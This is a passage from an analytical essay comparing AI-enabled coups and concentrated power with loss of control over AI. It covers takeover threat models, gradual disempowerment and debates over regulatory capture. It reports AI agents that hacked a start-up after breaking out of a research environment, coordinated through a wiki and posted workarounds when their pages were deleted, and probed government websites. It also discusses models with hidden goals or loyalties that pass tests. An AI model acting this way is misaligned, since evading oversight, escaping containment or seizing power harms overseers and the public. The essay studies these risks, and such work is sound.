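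This is a strong objection to the idea that today's autocrats can make themselves safe through automation. It is weaker in nonplus's scenario, because superintelligent systems could presumably maintain themselves. Gunitsky says one prominent AI researcher told him this would happen soon. The objection is also more about who rules than how many people do. Rome still had an emperor after the guard sold the throne in 193, and a dozen engineers who overthrew a dictator and kept his machines would still be fewer than 25 people.

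The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, for four reasons:

- AI systems can move across borders, and attackers can use them from anywhere.
- A state cannot frighten an AI agent with prison.
- It cannot inspire one with loyalty to the nation or the party.
- A regime that justifies itself by economic growth will have to manage many angry people whose work AI has made worthless.

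The points about prison and loyalty apply only if alignment fails, because a ruler does not need to threaten or inspire a machine that reliably does what he wants. Veitch expects authoritarian states' efforts to align AI with their values to fail, whereas nonplus assumes that alignment succeeds. Veitch's argument is a reason to lower the illustrative 60% but not to change the 23%. It should not reassure citizens much, because the ruler in Veitch's scenario loses power to AI that nobody can hold accountable.

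Jobless citizens are a more serious problem for a ruler, at least during the transition. A regime could lay off millions of people some years before it had machines that could control them.

Others doubt that AI is such a good tool of repression. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that it has inherent weaknesses, although people often think it solves authoritarians' problems. Bad information is one plausible weakness. People who fear the police hide what they think, so a model that learns from their messages may miss a rebellion. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warned in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could feed a ruler's own prejudices back to him. They thought this would make dictators more dangerous, since a deluded ruler may start a war before he falls.

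### Whether anyone can still correct it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanence as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, since showing that AI could help someone seize power does not show that they would keep it. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way of getting it back. Handing decisions to AI does not meet that standard while people can still overrule the system, replace it or reform the institutions around it.

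South Korea shows how quickly a country can reverse an abuse of power. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators climbed the fence and voted the decree down in under three hours, while many of the soldiers held back. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. Most of this would still be possible in a country that used AI widely, but AI systems doing the soldiers' job might not hold back, and they could stop legislators from getting in to vote.

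AI could also help people correct their rulers. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their past statements, a task that now takes time and expertise. This would make it harder for a president to remove checks on his power one at a time without voters noticing. Such checking would work only while citizens could choose AI that the president and his partners did not control.

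The speed of change is a bigger difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in ten years. At that rate, a government with a four-year term would see forty years' worth of change before the next election. Judging by the antitrust cases against Google, courts would take even longer to respond.

Slow changes allow more time to respond, but people may not agree that anything has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses of influence could reinforce one another. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs while the companies replacing them used their growing wealth to change the law and public opinion. No single step would look like a seizure of power. But the process could span several elections, and voters can act without proof of a catastrophe, as they did in November 2026 when they rejected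 data centres while AI companies still needed places to build.

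## How this danger resembles and differs from loss of control over AI

An AI system that escaped human control could be as hard to remove as a dictator with an automated army. Davidson breaks both dangers into three steps:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
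| 3 | The AI takes power for itself | The AI takes power for the group |

Whether a small group seizes power or humans lose control over AI, an AI system does the hacking, planning and fighting. The two dangers can also overlap, since a small group may control a misaligned system only until the system has a chance to take power itself.

### What they have in common

Both dangers require the same capabilities. A model that can break into military networks, design weapons or out-plan a general staff could do so for itself or for its owner, and testing these skills doesn't show whom it would serve. Davidson suggests that people who worry about AI takeover should work through detailed coup scenarios, because so much has been written about coups. But the comparison is limited because, in Naunihal Singh's account, plotters win by convincing officers that everyone else has joined, and few officers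 would knowingly join a machine. An AI system would need a human front man, or enough robots to do without officers.

Company secrecy could hide either danger. Davidson and colleagues warn that executives or officials could reserve a company's best models for themselves on security grounds. A responsible company might similarly restrict a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

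They also depend on what a company chooses to tell them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most capable models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI brought in two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the breach. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered roughly a week and left out a separate compromise of its own infrastructure.

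Outside researchers later found that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had been using a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or organisations linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down, but OpenAI apparently did not disclose the episode. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September about undisclosed agent activity and reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. If an executive had secretly told the agents to behave this way, outsiders would have seen much the same thing.

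Nobody can yet reliably tell whom a model serves. A model with a secret loyalty, like one with a hidden goal of its own, might behave well in tests and wait to act. The same examination could expose either. In an Anthropic exercise, three of four teams found an objective that the company had planted in a model. A secret loyalty might be easier to trace, because at least one person knows about it and may have left instructions or training data behind. But that person could also prepare the model for the tests, while a model whose goal arose by accident would have no such help.

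### Where they part

| | Loss of control | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goals win | The AI's, which may be an accident of its training | Those of the people who control the AI |
| Whether better alignment helps | Yes, and enough of it would prevent the danger | Not by itself, and it makes the AI a more reliable tool |
| What counts as evidence | Models that deceive testers, evade monitoring or exceed their instructions | Hidden instructions, exclusive access, dismissed officials, contracts that remove limits |
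| Who could stop it | Developers and governments, who would lose power themselves | Courts, voters, staff and rivals, perhaps against the wishes of whoever runs the AI |
| What is left for everyone else | Possibly nothing, if the AI has no use for people | Probably survival, on whatever terms the rulers choose |

Almost everyone loses if AI escapes control, including the executives and rulers who are best placed to prevent it. They may still risk it out of haste or overconfidence, but hardly any of them want it to happen. Concentrated power, by contrast, benefits the people who hold it. A chief executive who learns that the company's model might seize power for itself has a selfish reason to stop it, but he may have no such reason if he learns that the model could make him ruler of the country.

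The same AI behaviour can ease concern about coups and increase concern about loss of control. When a fictional chief executive told GPT-5.2 to delete evidence of violence, the model raised the alarm. Anyone worried about coups would be glad it did. Someone worried about loss of control might agree that the model was right but still wonder what else it would do when its judgement differed from its owner's.

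### A dictator with a perfectly obedient system

Suppose a dictator rules 40 million people with an AI system that does exactly what he intends. It reads every message, runs the courts and flies armed drones over the capital. He has not lost control of the system, which never acts against his will and would free a prisoner the same day if he told it to. But nobody else in the country can correct anything, and the system's obedience keeps power as concentrated as it can be.

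A less obedient AI system would leave gaps in a dictator's control. If he ordered the arrests of 1,000 journalists and the system ignored one order in a hundred, about ten journalists would still be free to publish. Progress on alignment would close these gaps by making the system more obedient.

One could argue that an AI serving a dictator isn't really aligned, but Kulveit and colleagues' definition separates the AI's alignment from the state's. They define alignment as how well a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively, and apply the term to states and economies as well as to AI. By their standard, the AI is aligned with the dictator while the state is badly misaligned with its citizens.

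A developer could instead train the AI to refuse tyrannical orders from anyone. That would help, but the AI would sometimes misjudge an order, so somebody would need to be able to overrule it. Otherwise, people would have given up control to a machine, however well it behaved. But if only a few people could overrule the AI, a would-be dictator would try to become one of them.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales gives a small group's use of AI to seize power as an example of how humanity could be disempowered. If a dictator used drones to control a country of 40 million people, it would make little immediate difference to everyone else whether the drones obeyed him or nobody. It could matter later, because the dictator might relent, and he will eventually die unless AI prevents it.

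### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence, is hard to classify as either concentrated power or loss of control over AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked and nobody tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems also depend on people to function. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending is equal to about 70% of it, so companies rely on the public for both workers and customers. They think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

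If AI does the work, companies and states depend less on people, who then have less bargaining power. Companies that insist on human decisions fall behind faster rivals, and states that rely on human soldiers and officials face similar pressure from other states. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to do without AI later.

Attempts to fix the problem in one place can make it worse in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to support people who have lost their jobs. Their incomes are safe, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

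Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people might be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy produces. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which are flourishing in some ways but have little influence in the states around them. In the more extreme one, companies run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

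At first this would look like concentrated power, because the owners of AI would gain most. But they could lose control too. AI systems' decisions might be too fast and complicated for them to follow, and owners who insisted on understanding each decision would lose business to those who didn't. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared the owners' position to that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings who once had absolute power became figureheads.

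The comparison is imperfect because kings and aristocrats lost power to other people who wanted it. AI that was reliably aligned with its owner would not seek power for itself. The owner could tell it to slow down and explain itself, though this would lose some business. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most plausible where competition is fierce. A ruler with no rivals could slow the AI down and keep control, which would be bad for everyone else.

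*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That may not hold, because AI companies need power stations, chip factories and investors who expect customers, and all of these could become scarce if workers were losing their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which almost all activity eventually serves AI operations, so human customers would no longer be essential, but it is much less clear how companies would survive until then.

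### A ruler who loses control of his own AI

A coup could turn into an AI takeover. Plotters who rely on AI because most people oppose them can't easily ask those people to supervise it. They have to let the system seize power and trust it to hand that power over. A misaligned system might let them hold power for as long as they were useful to it. It could even keep the ruler in office for years because foreign governments preferred to negotiate with a person. The ruler would go on giving orders, but the AI would carry out only those that served its goals. Power concentration would then have become loss of control, perhaps without anyone, including the ruler, knowing when it happened.

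If the AI does hand over power and keeps obeying, its alignment was probably fairly good, because successful human coups are more likely when alignment works. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the AI may obey only because it still needs the ruler. A cautious plotter could follow the same reasoning and might wait until alignment improves, so progress on alignment would make AI takeover less likely but would also remove a deterrent to coups.

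### OpenAI's agents and government websites

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents read public information from the Census Bureau and from two sites belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to private information and no changes to the SEC's systems. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) carried the story under a headline about agents "going rogue", which could suggest a break-in rather than the milder events OpenAI described.

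Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found more aggressive behaviour. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education site on 17 June, during more than 200,000 requests for data. Transluce also found failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI's agents. Other activity reached sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and agencies, and five states, and sometimes broke the sites' rules. Transluce found no case of agents obtaining non-public information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website.

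One question in a public test of web research asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils who reported race-related bullying, and the requests to the Department of Education match it. The agents had probably been told to find an answer rather than to hack anything, and tried whatever might work.

This incident is evidence of misalignment, because the agents went beyond what their developers presumably wanted. It is weak evidence of loss of control in the full sense, since nothing suggests that OpenAI was unable to shut them down, and even weaker evidence of power concentration, since nobody at OpenAI gained any power over a government agency. Altman called the earlier attack on Hugging Face the most severe event the company had seen.

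The incident shows how hard it is to tell the two dangers apart from outside. Transluce had to reconstruct what happened from public web archives, without seeing the agents' instructions or reasoning. In such records, agents that an executive had sent to probe a department could look just like agents that went too far in trying to finish a test. The government would have had to ask OpenAI which they were.

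### Are corporations already misaligned machines?

Two science-fiction writers have argued that corporations have been something like misaligned AIs for centuries. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Ted Chiang wrote that technologists who imagine an AI wrecking the world in pursuit of a single goal are describing their own companies, which pursue growth without questioning whether they should. Charles Stross called corporations slow AIs in a talk the same year, *Dude, You Broke the Future!* Kulveit and colleagues quote a similar account by Dominic Leggett, who describes corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett adds that American corporations have a right to political speech but lack the moral sense that restrains most human speakers.

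If they are right, the two dangers are the same, and a company too powerful to regulate is already an artificial agent out of control. The research group AI Impacts draws a different lesson in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which observes that corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and don't fully share human values, yet have not destroyed the world. Anyone who argues that AI with these features would destroy the world has to explain what makes corporations different.

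Unlike an AI system, a corporation is made of people. Its employees can refuse, leak or resign, and protests by Google's staff helped to end the company's work on Project Maven. Its directors, however ruthless, also need food and breathable air, and most have children who do too.

Corporations are also no cleverer than people. TSMC is superhuman in one sense, because it can make chips that nobody could make alone, but somebody at TSMC has to think of and understand each plan, and a government can hire people who are just as clever. A company can't outwit its regulators the way a chess program outwits a grandmaster, although it can often outlast them, as the antitrust cases show.

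The "singleness of purpose" is also exaggerated, because executives want prestige, political influence and an easy life as well as profit. Leggett warns that where regulation is weak, a corporation may be legally obliged to harm people if that benefits its shareholders. In practice, American courts rarely second-guess directors who turn down a profit for a plausible business reason.

These replies would be much weaker if a company replaced most of its staff with AI that was cleverer than people. Hardly anyone would be left to refuse an order, and regulators might not understand the company's plans. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to maximise its company's revenue. It might serve the company well until it had gathered enough influence to pursue revenue in much more harmful ways. Chiang and Stross's analogy therefore fits today's companies poorly, but it could become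 more accurate as companies automate.

### Which would be worse

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which is labelled a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though most people would probably rather live under a human ruler than under a machine.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life often does too. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and they can watch a model far more closely than anyone can a child. He finds current models more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

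Davidson compares the kind of human who would seize power with the kind of AI that would, because an average person would not and, one hopes, neither would an average AI. This can reverse the result of comparing averages. Suppose we could score everyone's values, with higher scores being better, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve. Humans average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their values are much less certain, with a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −2 would seize power, the humans who would do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6, which is worse.

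Davidson thinks this calculation makes AI look worse than it should. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect the law and accept correction. Training could fail to make an AI accept correction and still give it fairly decent goals. The calculation may also overrate humans, because people who seize power are more likely than others to be narcissistic or ruthless. Some humans enjoy cruelty or want revenge, and an AI would have less reason to want either.

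He also gives a reason to doubt his own conclusion. Future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, with much less training in kindness. If such a system took over, it might use the world's resources for something people would find worthless.

Critics developed this doubt while discussing *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought the argument was correct if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He expected developers to rely more on rewarding models for results, which he thought would make alignment harder. The agents that bombarded the Department of Education's website, apparently looking for a correct answer, fit his worry better than they fit Davidson's picture of patient and honest models.

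Another commenter pointed out that AI systems trained by reward often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. One system trained to identify tumours in medical images learned to identify rulers instead. Others thought that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a system's goals, because a clever enough system would behave well whatever its goals were, until it had the chance to take over.

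The critics' best argument is that a human ruler is less likely than an AI to cause extinction. Hardly any humans want everyone else dead, if only because most of what people want, from love to obedience, has to come from other people. An AI with an unintended goal might have no use for people. One commenter replied that no human has ever had absolute power, so we can't infer from history what someone would do with it. Hitler still needed millions of Germans, but a ruler who could replace people with AI might kill almost everyone he disliked and prefer the company of machines.

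That is possible, but a few survivors would still be better than none, because extinction can't be reversed and the survivors' descendants might one day live under someone else. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on AI takeover being unlikely to kill everyone. He gives some reasons to believe this but does not establish it. A sadistic ruler who could not be removed might be worse than extinction, as some commenters thought. Even so, one reader finished Davidson's arguments believing that human takeover would probably be better than AI takeover.

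Davidson has also written that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. By that ratio, anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10% should prefer a certain dictatorship to that risk, provided the dictatorship would eliminate it. But an attempted coup could easily make an AI takeover more likely, because plotters would have to trust an AI system with enough power to overthrow a government, and few people would be left to supervise it.

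## Whether warnings about uncontrolled AI serve corporate power

Some critics think warnings about AI escaping human control help the companies that build it. Critics on the left mostly say the warnings distract from what those companies are already doing. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says the warnings help the leading companies win rules that shut out smaller rivals.

### Distraction from present harms

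The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a sweeping version of the distraction charge in 2024. They traced the effort to build AI as capable as people back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. According to a summary by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that this effort harms marginalised groups and centralises power, while its leaders talk about "safety" to avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres call the beliefs behind it "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven movements that include transhumanism and effective altruism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the ideas came from, an AI system could still be capable of escaping control.

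The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is more concerned with who benefits from the warnings. *The AGI Mythology*, part of its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, argues that people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up. Their warnings make AI seem all-powerful, which attracts investors and customers. They also narrow the public debate to whether AI should be developed faster or slower, and give governments an excuse to neglect the harm AI is doing now. Nurses and parents, who know what AI does in a hospital or a classroom, get less of a hearing than engineers.

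AI Now's argument that talk of superhuman AI hid how shallow existing models were has aged badly. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) has also dated. It called the existential-risk thesis a distraction from the concentration of computing power, inflated by a financial bubble that hid weak revenues. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year.

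AI Now's argument about who benefits could still be right, since a warning can be true and also attract investors. But some people who worry about runaway AI also worry about corporate power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that AI could let corporations control the political system and "entirely drown out the voices of citizens".

Some critics of the industry now want to address both corporate power and the risk of uncontrolled AI. Common Dreams' *The Swarm of Corporate Executives Is the AI Threat* (2026) presents executives as the more frightening danger in its headline, but it also calls for better AI safety, monitoring and independent oversight. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, also take long-term risks seriously, though they think extreme claims about superintelligence make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

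### What people think after reading about doom

The distraction charge includes a testable claim that people who hear about catastrophe will care less about ordinary harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain (10,800 in total). They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

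Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

The headlines about existential risk did make people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

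| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Still significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, first experiment (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them, third experiment (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| Their impact, second experiment (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Their impact, third experiment (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

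The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, but much weaker evidence about politics. Participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Participants could also raise their ratings of every danger at once, while a legislator with time for one bill, an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

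Governments' choices give mixed evidence. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, to concentrate on the most serious risks. That is close to what the critics feared. But in May 2025 Trump signed a federal law against sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. California's governor signed a law on catastrophic AI risk that September and one protecting children from harmful chatbots two weeks later. We can't tell what any of these governments would have done if nobody had warned about extinction.

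Experts, at least, still seem to worry about corporate power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also asked its 272 experts to name the three kinds of risk that worried them most. Of these experts, 23.5% named power centralisation, slightly more than the 21.6% who named dangerous capabilities.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Sacks has accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture* for more than a year. The term usually means that an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it, but Sacks also uses it for rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). When Dario Amodei published a plan for regulating frontier companies on 30 November 2026, Sacks replied that big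 laboratories could absorb its fixed costs but businesses making small custom models could not.

An audit that cost every developer $20 million a year would take 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales, but about 0.03% of Anthropic's. Regulators have protected incumbents before. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes in the United States, approved no new major airline between 1938 and 1978.

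The start-up pays nothing, however, if the law exempts it. The main duties in California's 2025 law apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Such exemptions answer most of Sacks's point about small custom models. They are a weaker answer for a start-up that wants to compete directly with Anthropic, because it would have to pay for audits as soon as it became a serious rival.

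Sacks also objects to cooperation between the leading companies. In September Amodei proposed that they slow down together and let outside evaluators such as METR work in their offices. Sacks told them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", as quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), and said METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. A joint slowdown raises antitrust concerns because companies that agree to produce less usually do it to raise prices. It would be safer if a government set the terms and chose the evaluators. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks called fear of AI a "panic" and would leave safety to the developers. That would let them choose their own rules, so government oversight would be safer there too.

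Timothy Noah of The New Republic also worries about capture but reaches a different conclusion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), he thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The companies' behaviour gives critics some reason for suspicion. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. In October 2026 Anthropic put forward a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed overriding them. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Anthropic policy official then retreated from parts of the bill. Anthropic says it opposes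 overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them.

Other evidence counts against the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI's president helped fund a political network that favours light regulation, while Anthropic backed its opponent. If warnings of doom were a good way to win favourable laws, the industry would probably have united behind them. Congress had passed no such laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and lawmakers from both parties told Curi that AI executives had become a political liability.

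The companies have also slowed their own work because of their worries. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Such delays are a real disadvantage in a close race, though they are short for a company that says it may be building something it can't control.

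Some executives may want rules they can predict. In June, as Trump's officials were restricting models without clear legal authority, executives who had supported his deregulation were calling the crackdown worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (MRC Free Speech America, 2026) reports that even Sacks has acknowledged that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors.

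A company's motive for warning of a danger is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. In 2009 Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. Philip Morris may have supported the law to protect its market share, but cigarettes cause cancer either way.

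### Fear of China

Companies can benefit from fear of a rival country, just as they can from fear of AI. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which advised him to answer any suggestion of breaking up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) observes that supporters of deregulation usually defend it as necessary to keep up with competitors. Sacks says that an AI regulator would handicap the United States because China would not accept the same constraints.

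AI Now argues that warnings about runaway AI make this worse, because people who believe a technology could end the world will want to stop China from getting it first. It says the US government, under both Biden and Trump, pushed American AI companies ahead through investment, executive authority and a failure to regulate. It compares this with the 1980s, when fear of Japanese computing helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend about a billion dollars on a military AI programme that failed by its own standards. Japan's programme also fell far short of its goals, so the rival was much weaker than the Americans had imagined.

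China is a stronger rival than Japan was, and its police have already used AI to deal with protests. If China's government got far ahead in AI, people in other countries would have good reason to be afraid. Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he feared.

Even though the danger is real, it does not justify everything people propose in its name. Restricting chip sales to China directly slows Chinese developers. Excusing an American company from an audit helps only if the audit would have caused a significant delay. Chinese developers are probably only months behind, so a rule that delayed every new American model by three months could use up much of the lead. But requiring companies to report accidents or protect whistleblowers would cause almost no delay. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

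One test of whether competition with China is a pretext is whether people still invoke it when doing so would cost them money. The Trump administration has cited Chinese competition as a reason not to burden AI companies, but in August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. Anthropic sacrifices little by supporting chip controls, because it doesn't sell chips.

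A race also changes which kind of concentrated power is most likely. It makes an autocracy less likely to overtake the democracies, but it often brings companies and the state closer together, which makes it easier for a democratic leader to seize power with an AI company's help.

### A few trusted hands

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that many people who fear runaway AI are sincere, but they object that the usual remedy would create a different danger. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the nuclear-policy term *nonproliferation* for proposals to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. These include requiring licences to build advanced models, restricting exports, and banning *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

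If AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence, it makes sense to limit it to a handful of developers, because a government can monitor a small group. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the greater danger comes from people who use AI for their own ends, such as undermining democracy or exploiting workers. Defending against that means keeping power and resources from becoming concentrated, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. A measure that reduces one danger can therefore increase the other, and a compromise would not remove the conflict.

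*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nuclear controls work, as far as they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. According to the paper, AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and downloadable models trail the best ones by only a few months. A government that wanted to keep control would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on downloadable models and then perhaps on what researchers could publish. It would also need restrictions on the next powerful technology. All of these could still fail if one discovery made dangerous models cheap to train.

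The US government tried something similar with encryption in the 1990s. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that all such software give officials a way to decrypt data, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider a measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who didn't cause it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 does all three. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society harder to damage, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws or by screening orders for synthetic DNA, neither of which requires an official to decide who may have AI.

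The argument depends on how dangerous misaligned AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor call that risk speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is above zero. They expected that a badly behaved system would fail in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with more important ones, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this expectation, as OpenAI stopped some training and added controls. But the models gained access to Hugging Face by breaking out of a research environment, not because anyone had trusted them with it.

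AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes other parts of the essay, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. If the AI Futures Project is right, wide access could be very dangerous. Suppose each organisation with a given model has a 2% chance a year of losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 10% with five organisations and about 87% with 100.

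Wide access to models might also do less for equality than Narayanan and Kapoor hope because, as Amodei points out, open models still need computing power to train and run. Even if a government let everyone use AI, most of the benefits could still go to whoever owned the data centres. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". That concern is as good a reason to worry about who owns the chips as it is to oppose a licensing system that favours Anthropic.

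### Campaigners who use both arguments

In 2026 several opponents of corporate power took up the warnings about uncontrolled AI rather than dismissing them. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI (Newsweek, *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*, November 2026). He had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical on industrial labour condemned the power of a few very rich men over the poor. He later told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026), and people who fear loss of control would agree. He also warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, which is closer to the critics' concern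 that companies will blame their machines.

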